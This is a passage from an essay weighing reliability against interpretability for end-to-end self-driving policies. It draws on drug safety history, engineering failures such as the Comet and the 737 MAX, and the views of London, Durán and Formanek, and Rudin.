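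Drugs can also cause unexpected harm after they go on sale. Around 1980, after aspirin had been used for more than eighty years, doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism, according to its US label. The label also reports no serious skin rashes among 4,264 adults in trials, but rare cases appeared once the drug was on sale. The trials were only large enough to show that the risk was probably below about 1 in 1,400.

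| Case | What people knew | What they had checked | What was different in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge | How steady loads bend a bridge | Strength in a steady wind | The wind made a very slim deck twist |
| Comet | Repeated pressure cracks metal | A cabin section that earlier loading had toughened | Ordinary cabins had not had that loading |
| 737 MAX | How each part worked | Pilots' reactions to a simpler fault | A false reading set off the software and several alarms |
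| Aspirin | Its effects but not, until 1971, its mechanism | Decades of ordinary use | Nothing, but doctors noticed a rare harm |
| Modafinil | Its effects but not its mechanism | Trials with thousands of people | Many more people took it |

Engineers knew a great deal about all three machines and the failures still surprised them, so these cases don't show that understanding prevents surprises. The cases also aren't a fair sample, since people remember disasters more than designs that worked. They do support the critics' point about testing, because in each case the tests or calculations were sound only for the conditions they covered.

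### Can reliability justify use without an explanation?

In a 2019 essay on medicine, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it works, while theories have often misled them. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had some reason to expect each one to work.

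London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because people can understand it, more patients will be misdiagnosed.

His defence depends on regulators allowing a system only for the specific tasks on which it has been tested, and on developers testing it on varied data, comparing it with the existing alternative and continuing to audit it in use. These conditions restrict the spread of use that critics worry about. A robotaxi company can partly meet them by keeping its cars in areas where it has tested them. That is much harder for a company that sells its software to drivers who may use it on almost any road.

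Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a more general defence, developed for computer simulations. No person could check every step of a large simulation in a lifetime, but they argue that a scientist can still be justified in believing the result if it comes from a process that gives true results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso is a reason to expect another good one tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

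Much then depends on how anyone knows that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence, and a driving policy is weaker than a typical simulation on all of them:

- Verification and validation. Scientists can check a simulation's code against its equations and its results against measurements. A policy has no equations of good driving to check against, and measuring its rate of fatal crashes takes billions of miles.
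- Robustness analysis, which means building several different models and seeing where they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though they differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect. Driving models can agree and all be wrong, as they were when a wall blocked the road in *Fail2Drive*.
- A history of successes and failures. Waymo has a long one. But Durán and Formanek assume that a simulation is at some point "stabilized – as opposed to constant tinkering", and developers keep retraining their policies.
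- Expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own. An expert can often tell when a simulated epidemic looks implausible, but has no similar way to foresee what a network will do in a new scene.

They also require scientists to justify their trust in the tests. For driving, this means showing that a simulator predicts real crashes, which nobody has done for rare fatal ones. The defence works in principle, since people can be justified in trusting a policy without following every calculation in it. But they need much better evidence of reliability than they would for a system whose internal workings engineers could also check.

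### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

London assumes that people may have to choose between accuracy and understanding. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks they often don't have to. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret risk score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, so the comparison shows that a complicated secret formula can be unnecessary but doesn't show the same for neural networks.

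Rudin's work on New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. Her team was predicting equipment failures, and on a fixed data set the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find data errors and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. Rudin also cites a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which described the machine rather than the patient. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed this at once.

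She objects just as strongly to adding an explanation afterwards. If a second model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. A similar problem affects the driving models whose written reasoning had little effect on their steering.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she co-wrote, says the deployer should have to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely if ever qualify for deployment.

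This is difficult to apply to driving. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data, such as age and number of arrests, and camera images are the hardest case for it. She says that some interpretability can be built into image models without making them less accurate, and a structured end-to-end system attempts this. But to show that two driving systems perform equally well on fatal crashes, a developer would need billions of miles from each, and no amount of driving could prove that an equally good interpretable system doesn't exist.

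Her weaker proposal, which is more practical, would require companies that want to use a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. For driving, developers of pure end-to-end systems would have to publish a comparison with a structured system. It would be just as useful to see Waymo's figures for the pure end-to-end systems it rejected.

London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. If an interpretable system is just as accurate, London has no reason to object to it. If it is less accurate, the choice between the two systems depends on how many extra crashes the interpretable one would cause and how many later crashes engineers could prevent by understanding it. Nobody has those numbers for driving. Blackman, who reviewed this debate in medicine in 2025, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to every unexplained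 system. On that view, a robotaxi is harder to justify than a supervised car, although a driver has only a second or two to overrule the software, much less time than a doctor usually has.

### How far is a driving policy like a drug?

Modafinil tablets sold today contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trials. If a manufacturer changed the molecule, regulators would treat it as a new drug and ask for new trials. Self-driving companies, by contrast, keep retraining their driving policies.

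Regulators allow some changes to a drug without repeating the trials. To sell a generic version, a company must show that the generic delivers the same ingredient into the blood in nearly the same amount and at nearly the same rate as the original. US regulators generally require the ratio of generic to original to be between 80% and 125%. This works because pharmacologists have good reason to believe that the same molecule at the same concentration has the same effect, even when they don't know how the molecule produces it. Driving has no equivalent measurement, since two policies with almost the same test score can fail in different situations.

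Even if a company froze its policy, its surroundings would keep changing. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era* points out that a trained model has a "sell-by date", because its data describe one period. It adds that using a model widely can change the conditions it was trained for. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may start stepping out in front of them. Human bodies change much more slowly, although bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

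Drug trials also assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so if one group does better, the drug is probably the reason. Waymo's cars and human drivers don't get their trips at random, so analysts have to adjust for differences in roads, weather and time of day. Patients can also refuse a drug that nobody can explain, while pedestrians can't refuse to share the street with a car driven by a learned policy.

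Driving policies also have some advantages over drugs. Engineers can replay a recorded scene thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, while a doctor can't repeat a patient's dose under otherwise identical conditions. Engineers can also withdraw a bad policy from every car within days. These advantages make it reasonable to accept a driving policy with less advance evidence than the differences above would suggest, provided the company looks for problems and acts on them quickly.

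### What understanding adds

A reliable record shows that a system has worked, but engineers who understand the system can also predict where it will stop working. After the Tacoma Narrows collapse, engineers began testing models of new bridges in wind tunnels, and they can now estimate, before a bridge is built, the wind speed at which its deck will start to flutter. They can then choose a deck whose limit is well above any wind likely at the site. A robotaxi company can draw a boundary around the streets where it has tested its cars, but that boundary marks only the limit of its evidence. The learned controller may work well for miles outside it, or fail at an unusual junction inside it.

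Repairing a failure before diagnosing it can leave the fault in place, as happened with the Comet airliner. After the first break-up in January 1954, the airline stopped flying its Comets, and engineers made about 60 modifications to cover every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. A second Comet broke up 16 days later, because none of the modifications dealt with the real fault. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the cabin burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Knowing that metal fatigue was the cause, de Havilland used thicker metal and redesigned the windows, and later Comets carried passengers until 1980.

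Retraining a policy on clips that resemble a crash carries the same risk if a misleading cue caused the crash. Engineers may have to reproduce the failure, as they did with the Comet, and use intervention tests to find what the policy was responding to.

Understanding also makes it easier to change a design without creating a new fault. Boeing's revised 737 MAX software compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time it activates, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. Engineers could explain how each change blocked the sequence that led to the crashes, and regulators could check the parts that each change affected. But understanding had helped little between the two crashes. Within days of the first, Boeing and the FAA knew that a false sensor reading could force the nose down, and they told pilots how to respond but left the aircraft in service.

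An explanation doesn't remove the need for tests either. Once pharmacologists knew how aspirin worked, they could explain why it also irritates the stomach, and drug companies designed painkillers to avoid that side effect. One of these painkillers, Vioxx, went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.
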